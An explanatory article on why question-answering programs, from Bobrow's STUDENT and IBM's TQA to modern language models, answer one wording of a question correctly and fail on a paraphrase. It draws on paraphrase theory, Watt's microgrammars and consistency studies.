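# Why a language system understands one wording of a question and fails on another

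## What counts as the same question in different words

The *wording* of a question here means its particular words and their order, as opposed to what it asks. A *paraphrase* is a rewording that asks for the same thing, so a correct answer to one wording is also correct for the other. A computer system that answers questions in ordinary language usually handles some wordings of a question better than others. It may answer one correctly, reject a second and get a third wrong. The first programs that took typed English questions, in the 1960s, had this problem, and so do language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which learn from very large collections of writing to predict the next piece of text.

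### One quantity, five wordings

Two full boxes of eggs, twelve in each, stand on a kitchen table. Someone who wants to know how many eggs there are could put the matter to a machine in at least five ways:

1. the word "egg" typed out twenty-four times, once for each egg, and then "How many items are in this list?"
2. "What is 2 times 12?"
3. "How many eggs are in two dozen?"
4. "Maya buys two boxes of eggs. Each box holds twelve. How many eggs does she have?"
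5. "the total number of eggs", typed as a bare phrase next to a description of the table

A person in the kitchen treats these five wordings as one question. All of them lead to 24, so someone who has worked out one doesn't need to work out the rest. But they reach that number in different ways, and it takes some knowledge to see that they are equivalent. With the eggs, one has to know that a dozen is twelve. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) borrows another example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. If lines a, b and c each join a corner of a triangle to the middle of the opposite side, "the point where a and b cross" and "the point where b and c cross" describe the same point, but only someone who knows a little geometry can tell.

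### Strict equivalence and equivalence in context

*Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024) reports that no definition of paraphrase is universally accepted. The common definition requires the same meaning in different words, while looser ones require only that the two wordings have similar meanings or describe the same situation.

Questions with a checkable answer allow a stricter test. Two wordings are strictly equivalent if they have the same correct answer in every possible situation. The idea comes from the study of statements. *Reluctant Paraphrase* represents the meaning of a sentence by the set of possible worlds (ways things might be) in which the sentence is true. It counts two sentences as paraphrases even when one set only lies inside the other, whereas strict equivalence requires the two sets to be identical.

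"What is 2 times 12?" and "How many eggs are in two dozen?" pass this test because their answers don't depend on what is in the kitchen. "The total number of eggs" fails because it matches the others only while the table holds two full boxes. Maya's story also depends on context, since the reader has to assume that the boxes are full and that she had no eggs at home. Wahle's example of this dependence is "We met at the club" and "We met at the nightclub", which mean the same thing only if the club was a nightclub.

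Two questions that are equivalent in one context can stop being equivalent without anyone noticing. When two boxes that hold a dozen eggs each are full, the answer to both "How many eggs are in the two boxes?" and "How many eggs fit in the two boxes?" is 24. If someone then takes out two eggs, the answer to the first question becomes 22 while the second is still 24, so a system has to give different numbers to be right on both.

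Ordinary standards of paraphrase are too loose to catch this sort of slip. *What Is a Paraphrase?* (Bhagat and Hovy, 2013) lists 25 kinds of change that turn a sentence into an approximate paraphrase, most of which work only "in the appropriate context". One kind swaps a number for a nearby number, as when "at least 23" soldiers killed becomes "about 25". Two annotators reviewed ten sentence pairs of this kind and accepted the change in 19 of their 20 judgements. The swap may matter little to a newspaper reader, but anyone who asked for the figure gets a different one. Other changes depend on outside knowledge, such as who headed the government at the time. These made up 32% of the changes that Bhagat and Hovy labelled in a small sample from a Microsoft Research collection of paraphrases.

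A researcher who wants to show that a system is unreliable must first show that the two questions ask the same thing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, put each machine-written paraphrase through two checks. One language model judged whether the paraphrase asked for exactly the same information as the original question. A second model, which specialises in judging whether one text follows from another, had to find that each question followed from the other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 of the surviving pairs. They agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. Some of any measured inconsistency could come from the few pairs in every hundred that remain in doubt, although stricter checking did not change the researchers' conclusions.

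### The steps from a question to an answer

Teachers had a list of the steps people take to solve a written problem before anyone needed one for language models. In the mid-1970s, the Australian language educator M. Anne Newman developed a way of interviewing pupils about their mistakes in written mathematics. *Newman Error Analysis* (Ellerton and Clements, 1996) summarises her view that anyone facing a written problem goes through a fixed sequence: reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills and encoding. The Australian Council for Educational Research (ACER) explains transformation to teachers as working out what maths the problem needs. Process skills are the calculation, and encoding means writing the result properly.

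For a machine, it helps to divide comprehension into smaller steps and treat recalling facts as a separate one. The egg example then takes seven steps.

1. **Identify the quantity.** Maya's story mentions a person, boxes and eggs, and only the eggs need counting. "2 times 12" names no object at all.
2. **Recognise the sentence pattern.** "How many eggs are in two dozen?" is a full question. "The total number of eggs" has no verb, and a program with rules for full questions only has nothing to match it against.
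3. **Combine the words.** "Two boxes of twelve eggs" comes to 24 eggs and "two boxes and twelve eggs" comes to twelve, with one small word between them.
4. **Choose the operation.** "Times" is an *operator word*, one that a system reads directly as a calculation. Maya's story has no such word, so the multiplication has to come from "each" and from the situation. The typed-out list calls for counting.
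5. **Recall any fact needed.** Only the third wording depends on knowing what a dozen is.
6. **Compute.** Multiplying 2 by 12, adding 12 to 12 and counting up to 24 are different procedures, and each has its own ways of going wrong.
7. **State the answer.** "24" serves for all five. "Two dozen" is true and no help to someone who asked how many eggs are in two dozen.

The processing of two wordings can diverge at any of these steps. A program with no entry for "dozen" answers the second wording correctly but fails on the third, even though it can multiply.

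Ellerton and Clements's results suggest how much the difficulty can vary from question to question, at least for people. They tested 206 pupils in their seventh year of school, 145 in Malaysia and 61 in Australia, in the pupils' own languages. One item was a bare sum, 940 − 586. Another put almost the same sum into a story, asking how many students are absent from a school of 950 when 587 are present. The story made almost no difference. In Malaysia, 13% of pupils got the bare sum wrong and 12% the story; in Australia, the figure was 33% for both. A third item, also about subtraction, asked how many boys are in a room of 20 children if there are four more girls than boys. 90% of the Malaysian pupils and 59% of the Australians got it wrong. Most of the errors arose at transformation, and none in the calculation.

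The third item requires halving as well as subtraction, so it isn't a paraphrase of the other two and can't establish that wording alone caused the difficulty. It does show that pupils who can subtract may still not see what to subtract.

### Three kinds of system

The earliest approach is the *hand-written parser*. A parser is a program that turns a sentence into a structure or formula that a computer can act on, and in a hand-written parser, people write all the rules. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes one called Masque, which answered questions about geography. Its dictionary listed the forms of each word ("border", "borders", "bordering", "bordered") with a logical expression for each meaning. Masque turned "What is the capital of each country bordering Greece?" into a *formal query*, an exact logical expression of the question.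 The query was for every country that borders Greece, paired with its capital. In systems of this design, another program translates the query into the database's own language, and the database returns the answer.

A *trained parser* keeps the formal query but replaces the hand-written rules with learned ones. People collect sentences and pair each with its correct formula, and a program learns to map one to the other. *Learning Executable Semantic Parsers for Natural Language Understanding* (2016) gives an example in which the formula takes the primes, keeps those below 10 and picks the largest. The computer then runs the formula and gets 7. Later systems learned from questions and answers alone, without being given the formulas. This is hard because words do not correspond neatly to formulas. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (2016) includes a case where "how long" must become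 a subtraction of one date from another, though neither word refers to dates or subtraction.

A *language model* doesn't need a formal query. It reads the question as a string of tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and produces a reply one token at a time, using patterns from the text it learned from. Nobody wrote it a dictionary entry for "dozen" or a rule for "how many". The seven steps describe what such a system has to do, but they may not correspond to separate parts of the network. Engineers can also have a language model write the formal query, as a parser would, and have a database execute it.

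### Refusing a question and answering it wrongly

Masque could handle "What are the capitals of the countries bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden?" but not the same question without the second "bordering". This failure is a refusal, meaning that the system gives no answer and the user knows it.

Refusals also cause problems, because the user often cannot tell why the system refused. Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out that people keep rewording questions about salaries to a system that holds no salary data. Other people give up on a question that the system would have answered if they had reworded it slightly.

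A wrong answer can be harder to spot when a parser misreads the question, because it may then answer the question it settled on correctly. Tqa, an older system, translated its database query back into English so that users could check it before the lookup. *Never the Number* (Wu, 2026) proposes a similar safeguard for products built on language models. The model may help settle which question the user means, the user confirms it, and a fixed program with no language model in it produces the figure or declines. Wu objects to letting the model write the query because wrong totals are presented as confidently as right ones. If such a system is right 85% of the time, the user can't tell which answers are right. *Never the Number* gives no performance figures for the system it draws on, so it doesn't show how many useful questions this design turns away. But Wu's objection holds wherever users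 can't inspect how an answer was produced.

Language models can also decline to answer. For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so that "I don't know" is counted separately from an error.

### Consistency and accuracy

A user who suspects a wrong answer can ask the question again in different words. If the question requires multiplying 2 by 12 and the system answers 24 once and 14 the other time, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong. But if the system adds 2 and 12 both times, it answers 14 twice, and comparing the answers doesn't expose the error.

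*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a system answers correctly. *Consistency* is giving the same answer to every paraphrase of a question, whether or not the answer is right. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues measured the two separately by having models complete pairs such as "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". For comparison, they included a trivial method that always gives the most common answer for that type of fact, whatever the subject, and it was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate.

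Good accuracy can hide poor consistency. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and also 80 of their 100 paraphrases. It may have got the same 80 right both times. Or it may have got 60 right in both wordings, 20 only in the first and another 20 only in the second, in which case its success on 40 of the questions depends on the wording, even though its overall score is the same. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 GPT (3.5 to 4.1), Llama and Qwen models and found that rewording typically changed accuracy by no more than 5 points, but changed the verdict on individual questions in up to 23% of cases.

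Elazar and colleagues observed that the training of the models of their day did not explicitly aim at consistency. A model that learns to predict the next word gets no separate signal when it answers two wordings of the same question differently. When they added a penalty for such disagreements to the training of BERT, an early language model from Google, it became more consistent, even on types of fact that the extra training had left out, but it was still far from fully consistent.

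## How STUDENT matched phrases word by word

STUDENT was a program that solved story problems like those in school algebra books. Daniel Bobrow wrote it for his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), under the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. A user typed a problem in English, and the program's hand-written parser turned it into equations. The program then solved them and printed the answer as a sentence. *Natural Language Input for a Computer Problem Solving System* (Bobrow, 1964) includes enough of the program's rules and printouts to show exactly why it solved one wording of a problem and got stuck on another.

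Bobrow chose algebra partly because it made the steps after interpreting the English easier. Equations can represent the information in an algebra word problem, and programmers already knew how to solve equations.

### From an English sentence to 162

One of Bobrow's problems is a single long sentence about Tom, who advertises for customers. The first part begins with "if" and makes "the number of customers Tom gets" equal to twice the square of 20 per cent of "the number of advertisements he runs". The second part sets the number of advertisements he runs at 45, and the last part asks for the number of customers Tom gets.

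STUDENT first made the same substitutions in every problem, regardless of context. It changed "twice" to "2 times", "per cent" to "percent", and "square of" to "square". It then looked up each word in a dictionary and tagged the ones that had an entry. "Times", "square", "percent" and "of" were tagged as operators, "gets" as a verb, "he" as a pronoun and "what" as a question word. "Customers", "advertisements" and even "runs" had no tag and were left unchanged.

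Next, STUDENT split the sentence by matching it against templates. One template matched the word "if", any words, a comma, a question word, and any words, in that order. It divided the sentence into a statement and a question. A second template split the statement at a comma followed by "and". This left three simple sentences, two statements and a question.

STUDENT turned the "is" in each sentence into an equals sign. It then split the phrases on either side by looking for operators in a fixed order. "Percent" came first and changed 20 into 0.2, followed by "times" and "square", and then "of". Because the program handled "square" before "of", it squared everything after "square", or 0.2 of the advertisements. If it had split the phrase at "of" first, it would have squared only the 0.2, and Tom would have ended up with 2 × 0.04 × 45 = 3.6 customers.

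The result was three equations. Here C stands for "number of customers Tom gets", A for "number of advertisements he runs" and X for a new unknown that the program created for the question:

- C = 2 × (0.2 × A)²
- A = 45
- X = C

Twenty per cent of 45 is 9, the square of 9 is 81, and twice 81 is 162. STUDENT printed that the number of customers Tom gets is 162.

### A different phrase is a different unknown

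The letters C and A are shorthand for the reader. STUDENT used the phrases themselves as unknowns, word for word except that it dropped any "a" or "the". Any word that was neither an operator nor a word to replace became part of a name. Under Bobrow's rule, names that differed at all stood for different quantities.

Tom's problem works because "number of advertisements he runs" occurs twice in exactly the same words. If the second phrase had been "the number of advertisements Tom runs", the program would have had one unknown in its first equation and a different one, equal to 45, in its second. A reader can see that "he" is Tom, but without some further rule the program could not have connected the two unknowns. It would have failed at identifying the quantity, before any arithmetic began.

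In a problem about old units of length, STUDENT would have treated "fathom" and "fathoms" as two unrelated units, so Bobrow stored plurals for it and had it convert every unit to the plural. The problem asked how many spans make one fathom, and the program also had to require an answer in spans. Otherwise, Bobrow wrote, it would have answered that 1 fathom is 1 fathom.

STUDENT could handle some rewordings because Bobrow had written templates for them. "Mary has 3 guppies" has no "is" to serve as an obvious equals sign, so a template rearranged the subject, verb, number and thing counted into "the number of guppies Mary has is 3". A similar template handled "Tom has twice as many fish as Mary has guppies", and STUDENT calculated that Tom has 6 fish. The verb hardly mattered. The same template handled Bobrow's example of witches who brew 3 magic potions, with no information about witches or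 brewing. STUDENT could not interpret a sentence pattern that had no template, a weakness common to hand-written grammars.

Templates can rearrange words, but they can't show that two quite different phrases describe the same people. Bobrow's example is "students who passed the admissions test" and "successful candidates". Nothing in STUDENT connected passing a test with success, so it couldn't match the two phrases unaided. A user could tell it beforehand that one phrase "sometimes means" the other. If STUDENT then got stuck on a problem, it would try replacing the first phrase with the second and start again.

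STUDENT made optional replacements only when it could not solve a problem without them, because the same phrase may need to be expanded in some problems but not others. If a problem gives the perimeter of a rectangle as twice the perimeter of a triangle, the program can treat "perimeter of the rectangle" as a single variable. If the problem asks for the length and width, the program has to replace the perimeter with twice their sum.

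### Two rules for matching different phrases

STUDENT could try other things when its equations had no solution. Eugene Charniak, who wrote a program for calculus problems at MIT a few years later, took much of his plan from Bobrow and began by going through STUDENT's weaknesses. Charniak (1968) explains in *CARPS, a Program Which Solves Calculus Word Problems* that STUDENT had two rules for deciding that two different phrases named the same quantity.

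STUDENT's first rule equated two phrases if they were identical except that one had a pronoun where the other had some group of words. This rule lets the program handle the reworded version of Tom's problem, since "the number of advertisements he runs" and "the number of advertisements Tom runs" differ only in "he" and "Tom".

Under the second rule, the program equated two phrases if the later one appeared whole and unbroken inside the earlier one. People often shorten a phrase in this way once they have used it in full. A textbook chapter on the program, O'Reilly's *STUDENT*, prints Tom's problem without the second "he runs". By Bobrow's rules, this version would fail at the first attempt and succeed at the second, when the program finds "number of advertisements" inside "number of advertisements he runs".

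The table shows how the rules apply to pairs of phrases from Bobrow and Charniak, assuming the program had already failed to solve the problem without those rules.

| Earlier phrase | Later phrase | Same thing? | Result in STUDENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| the number of guns the Russians have | the number of guns they have | Yes | Equated, by the pronoun rule |
| the length of a rectangle | the length | Yes | Equated, by the shortening rule |
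| the volume of the pile | the pile's volume | Yes | Two separate unknowns |
| street light | street | No | Equated, by the shortening rule |

"The volume of the pile" and "the pile's volume" mean the same thing and share both nouns, but both rules miss them because neither phrase has a pronoun or contains the whole of the other. The containment rule does match "street light" with "street", because it ignores which word is the main one. Shortening "the length of a rectangle" to "the length" keeps the main noun, so the phrase still refers to a length, but shortening "street light" to "street" removes the main noun and leaves a phrase that refers to a street.

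The pronoun rule could also produce wrong matches. As Bobrow describes it, the rule allowed a string of any length in place of the pronoun and did not require the program to work out whom the pronoun referred to. In a problem with one figure for Russian guns and another for German guns, "the number of guns they have" would match both.

One of Charniak's examples starts from a problem that STUDENT solved correctly. A car travels 15 miles on a gallon of gas, and Boston is 250 miles from New York. How many gallons does a trip between the two cities take? The program's first equations contained three long phrases: the gas consumption of the car, the distance between the cities and the number of gallons for the trip. Because nothing connected these phrases, STUDENT searched its store of general facts, using the first word of each phrase as a key and skipping "number of". It found two formulas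 for distance. One, speed multiplied by time, did not help. The other was gas consumption multiplied by "number of gallons of gas used".

Each of the three short phrases in this formula appeared within one of the long phrases in the problem, so the shortening rule treated each matching pair as equal. The program then divided 250 by 15 and printed 16.66 gallons.

Charniak then changed only the question, making it about a trip between Paris and Peking. He worked out that STUDENT would still have answered 16.66 gallons. The new phrase, like the old one, contains the formula's "number of gallons of gas used", and the rule ignores whatever comes after those words, including the names of the cities.

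STUDENT did not compare the cities in the original problem either. The distance given is between Boston and New York, and the trip is between New York and Boston, which a person recognizes as the same two places. The program reached the right answer by the same steps that produce the wrong one for Paris and Peking, so its success on the original problem doesn't show that it matched the trip to the distance.

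A careful user could have caught the mistake, because STUDENT printed every assumption of this kind before it gave the answer. One line would have equated "distance" with the distance between Boston and New York, which would look odd to anyone who had asked about Peking. A user who read only the answer would see a plausible number of gallons.

Matching by phrases also limited how the program could use a formula. Once it had equated the "distance" in a formula with one distance, it could not use the word for any other distance in that problem. Bobrow acknowledged that STUDENT could not solve problems that need "distance equals speed times time" for two different journeys. It could not have solved a problem about two trains leaving two stations, for example, even though it had the right formula and could do the arithmetic.

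Charniak thought Bobrow had probably left some of these difficulties unsolved because STUDENT worked without solving them and had already filled the computer's memory. He thought it mattered more that STUDENT could store information only in equations. The sentence "A ship is traveling east" contains useful information but no equation. STUDENT had no entries for objects such as a pile or a car, only phrases containing those words. Charniak's program, CARPS, instead built a tree for each object, with the object's name at the top and facts about it underneath. In a problem about a ship, CARPS stored the ship's position and velocity under the same "ship" entry.

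### Words that count and words that calculate

Operator words caused a different kind of failure. STUDENT's problem with names was recognizing that two strings referred to the same quantity. An operator word could be either an instruction to calculate or just part of a name, and STUDENT had to distinguish the two, since many English words for arithmetic also have other uses.

"Of" is the clearest case. Bobrow explains that it means multiplication after a fraction, so ".5 of the profit" is 0.5 times the profit. It has no such meaning in "Queen of England". The program distinguished the two uses by checking the word just before "of". This check let it handle Tom's problem, where "of" follows a number in "20 percent of" and the word "number" in "number of advertisements".

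But the program as Bobrow ran it treated "of" as multiplication after any number, not only after a fraction. It therefore read "2 of the boys who passed" as 2 multiplied by the boys who passed. If ten boys passed, the phrase refers to two of them, but the program's formula gives 20. Bobrow's simple remedy was to treat "of" as multiplication only when the number before it is less than 1.

The word "times" was harder because it can mean multiplication, as in "2 times 12", or occasions, as in "the number of times I went to the movies". The second phrase as a whole names a single quantity. But STUDENT's dictionary listed "times" as an operator, so the program split the phrase at that word and treated it as the product of "number of" and "I went to the movies", neither of which is a quantity.

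Rewording the phrase as "the number of visits I made to the movies" avoids the trouble. It refers to the same count, but it has no "times" in it, and its "of" follows the word "number", so Bobrow's rules would keep the phrase whole and use it as a name. A user who didn't know the list of operators would have had no reason to prefer one wording to the other. When choosing an operation, the program finds a multiplication in only one wording, although both call for counting. Keywords of this sort can mislead people and language models too.

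Punctuation could also cause STUDENT to split a sentence in the wrong place. The template that divided Tom's problem at a comma followed by "and" did the same to "Tom has 2 apples, 3 bananas, and 4 pears", leaving "4 pears" as a separate sentence.

Even the automatic substitutions could interfere with each other. A user could tell STUDENT that "one" always means 1 and that "one half" always means 0.5, but the order mattered because STUDENT applied the most recent instruction first. If the user gave the rule for "one half" first, STUDENT would change every "one" to 1 before it looked for "one half". It would then find only "1 half", for which it had no rule.

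The method worked well when the operators fit the sentence. In another of Bobrow's problems, the price of a radio is $69.70, which is 15 percent less than the marked price. The program treated "percent less than" as a single operator. It subtracted 15 from 100, divided the result by 100 to get 0.85, and multiplied the marked price by that number. It then solved the resulting equation to get a marked price of $82. Adding 15 percent to $69.70 would wrongly give about $80.

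### Did STUDENT understand English?

Bobrow wrote that STUDENT understood English, but by "English" he meant only the part that the program allowed. Under his narrow definition, a computer understands a subset of English if it accepts sentences in the subset and answers questions from the information in them. Bobrow called STUDENT "a first step toward natural language communication with computers" and expected further work on his theory of language to produce much more sophisticated systems. He thought the same techniques could lead to something of practical value on a larger computer, but that a program able to understand even a very large part of English was a long way off.

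Minsky was less guarded. He described the program as a demonstration of "the power of using meaning to solve linguistic problems", and he wrote in *Scientific American* that it "understands English", without giving "understands" a special definition.

In a chapter of *What Computers Can't Do* on AI research from 1962 to 1967, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) accepts that Bobrow's definition is accurate as far as it goes. But he objects that "understanding" in Bobrow's sense has nothing to do with what people normally mean by the word, and that Minsky relied on the confusion between the two.

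Dreyfus's main argument is that STUDENT's success in algebra gives no reason to expect success elsewhere. The pieces of a story problem have to fit together into solvable equations, which settles many questions about the sentence that would otherwise stay open. Ordinary conversation has no such requirement. In his view, restricting the program to algebra therefore removes the ambiguity that makes language hard for a machine. He cites the phrase about going to the movies as a sign of how far the program was from grasping meaning.

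Dreyfus also answers Minsky's claim about learning. Minsky had been impressed that a user could type in "distance equals speed times time" once and STUDENT could then solve a whole new class of problems. Dreyfus replies that the machine had gained an equation without understanding it as a formula, since it could not apply the equation twice in one problem. He concludes that people who did not already assume that all orderly human behaviour can be reduced to rules would see STUDENT as "a trick which says nothing either for or against the possibility of machine understanding".

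Bobrow and Dreyfus agree on most of the facts, including the movies example, which Dreyfus took from Bobrow, but they disagree about what the program was a first step towards. The phrase-matching rules give Dreyfus good support on the narrower question of what this program understood, because a system that can't connect a pile's volume with the volume of the pile understands very little about either. But these rules don't show that better ones would fail. Bobrow's remedy for "2 of the boys" is a single extra test, and a rule for possessives would let the program match the two phrases about the pile.

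The same example is also a difficulty for Bobrow's own definition. STUDENT may fail on a problem about the pile because the wording changes halfway through, even if it accepts every sentence and the problem contains everything needed for the answer. Bobrow himself warned that a problem in acceptable English might still be beyond the program if two phrases for the same object were more than "slightly different".

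STUDENT's difficulties were also unlike a person's. One of its problems was an old puzzle: Mary is twice as old as Ann was when Mary was as old as Ann is now, and Mary is 24. How old is Ann? Bobrow reports that a graduate student needed more than five minutes to solve it, while STUDENT took less than one. Bobrow had given STUDENT a special rule that replaces "was when" with an unknown number of years ago and splits the sentence there. This left ordinary equations, which STUDENT solved to find that Ann is 18. Any person would find it easier to see that "the pile's volume" and "the volume of the pile" mean the same thing than to solve this puzzle.

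When all its rules failed, STUDENT listed the phrases it was treating as unknowns and asked whether the user knew of any more relationships among them. In one problem, a ship has a gross weight of 20,000 tons and a net weight of 15,000 tons, and the question is how much its cargo weighs. The program had no fact that linked the three weights. The user typed that the cargo's weight is the difference between the other two, and STUDENT answered 5,000 tons. Bobrow thought exchanges like this would soon teach people to write in the kind of English the program could handle.

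Bobrow wrote that STUDENT could not solve most of the story problems in standard textbooks as printed, but he had learned to reword them and could usually find a paraphrase of almost any of them that it would solve. He does not say how many he tried or how much rewriting they took, and he knew the program's rules better than any other user could.

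## Hand-written grammars that accept one sentence and reject its paraphrase

Bobrow had written STUDENT's rules, so he could usually find a wording that it would accept. Other users of such programs had to guess. In April 1965, William Watt argued in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* that their guesses would go wrong in predictable ways. Watt was himself writing a partial grammar of English at the US National Bureau of Standards, and he thought the builders of such grammars had overlooked a serious obstacle to their use.

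A *microgrammar*, in Watt's terminology, covers only some English sentences. The user types ordinary English but has to stay within the part the program can analyse. Watt compares this user to an American archaeologist who meets a French colleague with a little English. The American starts with something simple, such as "The Toltecs dominated the Yucatecan Maya", sees that his colleague follows, and tries a slightly harder sentence. Each time, he assumes that a sentence similar to one that worked will work too, which Watt calls *extrapolation*. Sooner or later, he tries a sentence that his colleague can't follow, perhaps one that begins "Whether or not this coincidence was meaningful".

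The Frenchman has less trouble staying within the English they share. Any English expression he makes up is partly unfamiliar to him, so he notices that he is taking a risk. Someone writing in the programming language ALGOL is in much the same position. The American gets no such warning because he knows that both sentences he is comparing are good English. Watt concluded that people find it easier to avoid unfamiliar expressions than familiar ones, which would make part of one's own language harder to stay within than an artificial language. He considered this highly plausible but knew of no experiment that had tested it.

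A user could memorise a very small grammar but could say little with it. Watt wanted larger grammars whose limits people would rarely cross by accident. He called a fragment of English *habitable* if its users can stay within it.

### Four kinds of extrapolation

Suppose a program has just accepted "Is a neuron here?" Watt sorted the sentences a user might try next into four kinds, depending on whether the user changes the sentence structure or a word, and by how much.

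| Kind of extrapolation | What the user tries after "Is a neuron here?" |
|---|---|
| Syntactic, close | "Is there a neuron here?" |
| Syntactic, loose | "Are there any neurons here?", "Can you find any neurons here?" |
| Lexical, close | "Is an astrocyte here?" |
| Lexical, loose | "Is a cell here?", "Is a larynx here?", "Is a zeppelin here?" |

The syntactic changes produce paraphrases or near-paraphrases, while the lexical changes usually produce a different question. For example, an astrocyte is another type of brain cell, so if there is an astrocyte here and no neuron, the answer to "Is a cell here?" is yes, but the answer to "Is a neuron here?" is no. Watt wanted a grammar to allow for both sorts of change because users make both. Users can also combine the two, as in "Are there any astrocytes here?"

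He expected the setting to rule out all but the close changes in wording and the mildest of the loose ones. Someone who uses a computer to discuss brain tissue, and has heard that it knows only a little English, won't ask about zeppelins. A poor typist also has a reason to avoid a question as long as "Do you see anything in the way of a neuron here?"

### A grammar with one rule missing

A toy grammar shows how the closest of these paraphrases can fail. It has two rules, in which the arrow means "can consist of":

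1. Question → "is" + Thing + "here"
2. Thing → "a neuron" or "an astrocyte"

Given "Is a neuron here?", a parser with these rules matches "is", looks for a Thing, finds "a neuron" and then finds "here". It accepts the sentence and can turn it into a formal query that checks for neurons. Given "Is there a neuron here?", it matches "is" and looks for a Thing again, but the next word is "there". No Thing starts with "there", and the grammar has no other rule for questions, so the parser rejects the sentence. The program could have run the query that the sentence calls for. It fails at recognising the sentence pattern, for want of one rule:

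3. Question → "is there" + Thing + "here"

This rule has to produce the same query as rule 1. It also lets in "Is there an astrocyte here?", because it works with every Thing. "Are there any neurons here?" still fails and needs two more rules:

4. Question → "are there any" + Things + "here"
5. Things → "neurons" or "astrocytes"

The grammar started with two sentences and now accepts six. But a user who has seen "Are there any neurons here?" work may well leave out "any" next time, and the parser will reject "Are there neurons here?"

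The original two-rule grammar is also harder to guess than it looks. Watt had heard an eminent linguist argue that "Is a neuron here?" is too odd to be English. On that view, the program accepts a sentence that isn't English while rejecting the normal wording.

Watt proposed filling such gaps in advance to give the grammar a property he called *extrapolative symmetry*. For every sentence structure it accepts, the grammar's writer should add all the common structures that paraphrase it. A grammar that accepts "A neuron is to the left of an astrocyte" should also accept "An astrocyte is to the right of a neuron". The writer would also have to cover other common changes, such as from one neuron to several, because people make those too.

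He considered two other ways to fill the gaps. A linguist could stand by the user and add a rule after each failure, which he called the dullest and least practical solution. Or a program could analyse as much of a sentence as possible and extend the grammar to cover the rest, but this would take a much more powerful program than any he knew of.

Watt did not know whether the work would ever end, since the author would never catch up if every new rule prompted as many new guesses as the last. He acknowledged that a fully symmetrical grammar might be a grammar of nearly all English. But he hoped the work would end, because he assumed that only a few kinds of guess are common. The author could then test the grammar on people as it grew, and stop when they seldom went beyond it. In 1965, Watt had begun to expand his own grammar, PLACEBO IV, and planned such tests but had no results. He expected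 grammars of this kind to end up as "curiosities" if they could not be made habitable.

### 788 questions from a planning office

Thirteen years later, city planners tried a much larger hand-written grammar in their work. Throughout 1978, IBM's TQA, the system that translated its queries back into English for checking, answered questions for the planning department of White Plains, New York. Its database recorded the owner, address, use and area of each of about 10,000 parcels of land. During the gasoline shortage of 1974, someone had to search these records by hand to find the gas stations, so that police could direct traffic there. With TQA, a planner could type "Where are the gas stations in traffic zone 579?" and get five addresses.

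Fred Damerau, in *Operating Statistics for The Transformational Question Answering System*, counted what happened to the 788 questions that people typed that year.

| Event | Number | As a share of the 788 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The system completed the question | 513 | 65.1% |
| The parser could not turn the sentence into a query | 147 | 18.7% |
| The user typed a word that was not in the dictionary | 119 | 15.1% |
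| The system asked which meaning of a word the user intended | 119 | 15.1% |
| The system found nothing in the database | 61 | 7.7% |
| Processing broke off, usually because of a machine failure | 53 | 6.7% |
| An error in the program stopped the question | 39 | 4.9% |
| The user cancelled | 21 | 2.7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one question could cause several events. For example, a user could replace an unknown word and still get an answer. "Area" could mean floor area or parcel area, and if the context didn't make the meaning clear, the system asked the user to choose.

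The figure of 65.1% probably overstates the system's performance in some ways. It includes questions for which the system found nothing in the database, often because the information wasn't there but sometimes because the program had misread the question. Excluding all of those, at least 452 questions, or 57%, retrieved something. Some users who got stuck telephoned the developers, who suggested a wording that worked. The planners also avoided personal pronouns and "each", which they knew the system couldn't handle, so the figure doesn't reflect the failures those words would have caused.

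Other circumstances lowered the figure. In the summer, student interns tried the system, sometimes for fun, and asked about things it did not cover. The system completed 57.9% of questions in June, compared with 84.6% in April. Damerau did not think the experiment could support strong claims about success rates. That would have required a controlled test of an unchanging system, but IBM had kept changing TQA to fix the problems its users found.

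By making those changes, the developers did from a distance what Watt's linguist would have done at the user's shoulder. When Damerau's group reran the failed sentences on the May 1979 version, a little over 60% of them worked, once someone had corrected the spelling and settled any ambiguities. But the developers had already seen these sentences, so the rerun shows that they could repair known gaps, not how often a planner's next new wording would have failed.

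TQA's own output sometimes led users to type wording it could not handle, a cause of failure outside Watt's four kinds. The system stored "gas station" as a single unit and printed it as one on the screen. Users tended to copy the system's wording even when it had accepted their own, and some began to type "Gas Station" with capital letters. The program treated this as a name, searched for a property owner called Gas Station, and found none. The developers changed the program to repeat what the user had typed, or a variant that it would accept.

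### What users come to expect

The planners avoided some constructions and never tried others that TQA would have accepted. Androutsopoulos and colleagues distinguish two mistakes that users make about a system's limits. A *false positive expectation* (Watt's extrapolation) arises when one success leads the user to expect others, as when a user sees Masque answer a question about countries "bordering the Baltic and bordering Sweden" and assumes that it can handle "and" in general. A *false negative expectation* arises when one failure leads the user to assume that equally difficult questions will fail too, though some would succeed. Watt wrote little about this second mistake, which is harder to detect because the records don't include questions that nobody typed.

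The survey by Androutsopoulos and colleagues gives some support to Watt's suspicion that an artificial language might be easier to stay within. The rules of a formal query language are usually written down, and any correctly formed query gets an answer. But the survey also describes an experiment in which 55 people, from novices to programmers, tried the database language SQL, a graphical interface and an English interface. None of the three was best overall. English seemed to do better on questions that combined data from many tables and on questions that differed from those in the training session. The experiment measured how many queries succeeded and how long they took, not how often people overstepped the grammar, so it doesn't test Watt's claim directly. It does suggest that English can still have advantages when users can't see the limits of what the system accepts.

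LIFER, a 1970s tool for building English interfaces, let users add to the wordings an interface accepted. One application answered questions about a naval database. LIFER compared each question with templates such as "what is the ATTRIBUTE of the SHIP", where each word in capitals stood for a category, so this template matched "what is the length of the *Constellation*". According to Paris's 1985 survey, *Towards More Graceful Interaction*, users could type "Define compsci like CS" to make one word a synonym of another. They could also define a whole sentence, so that "describe John" meant "print the height, weight and age of John".

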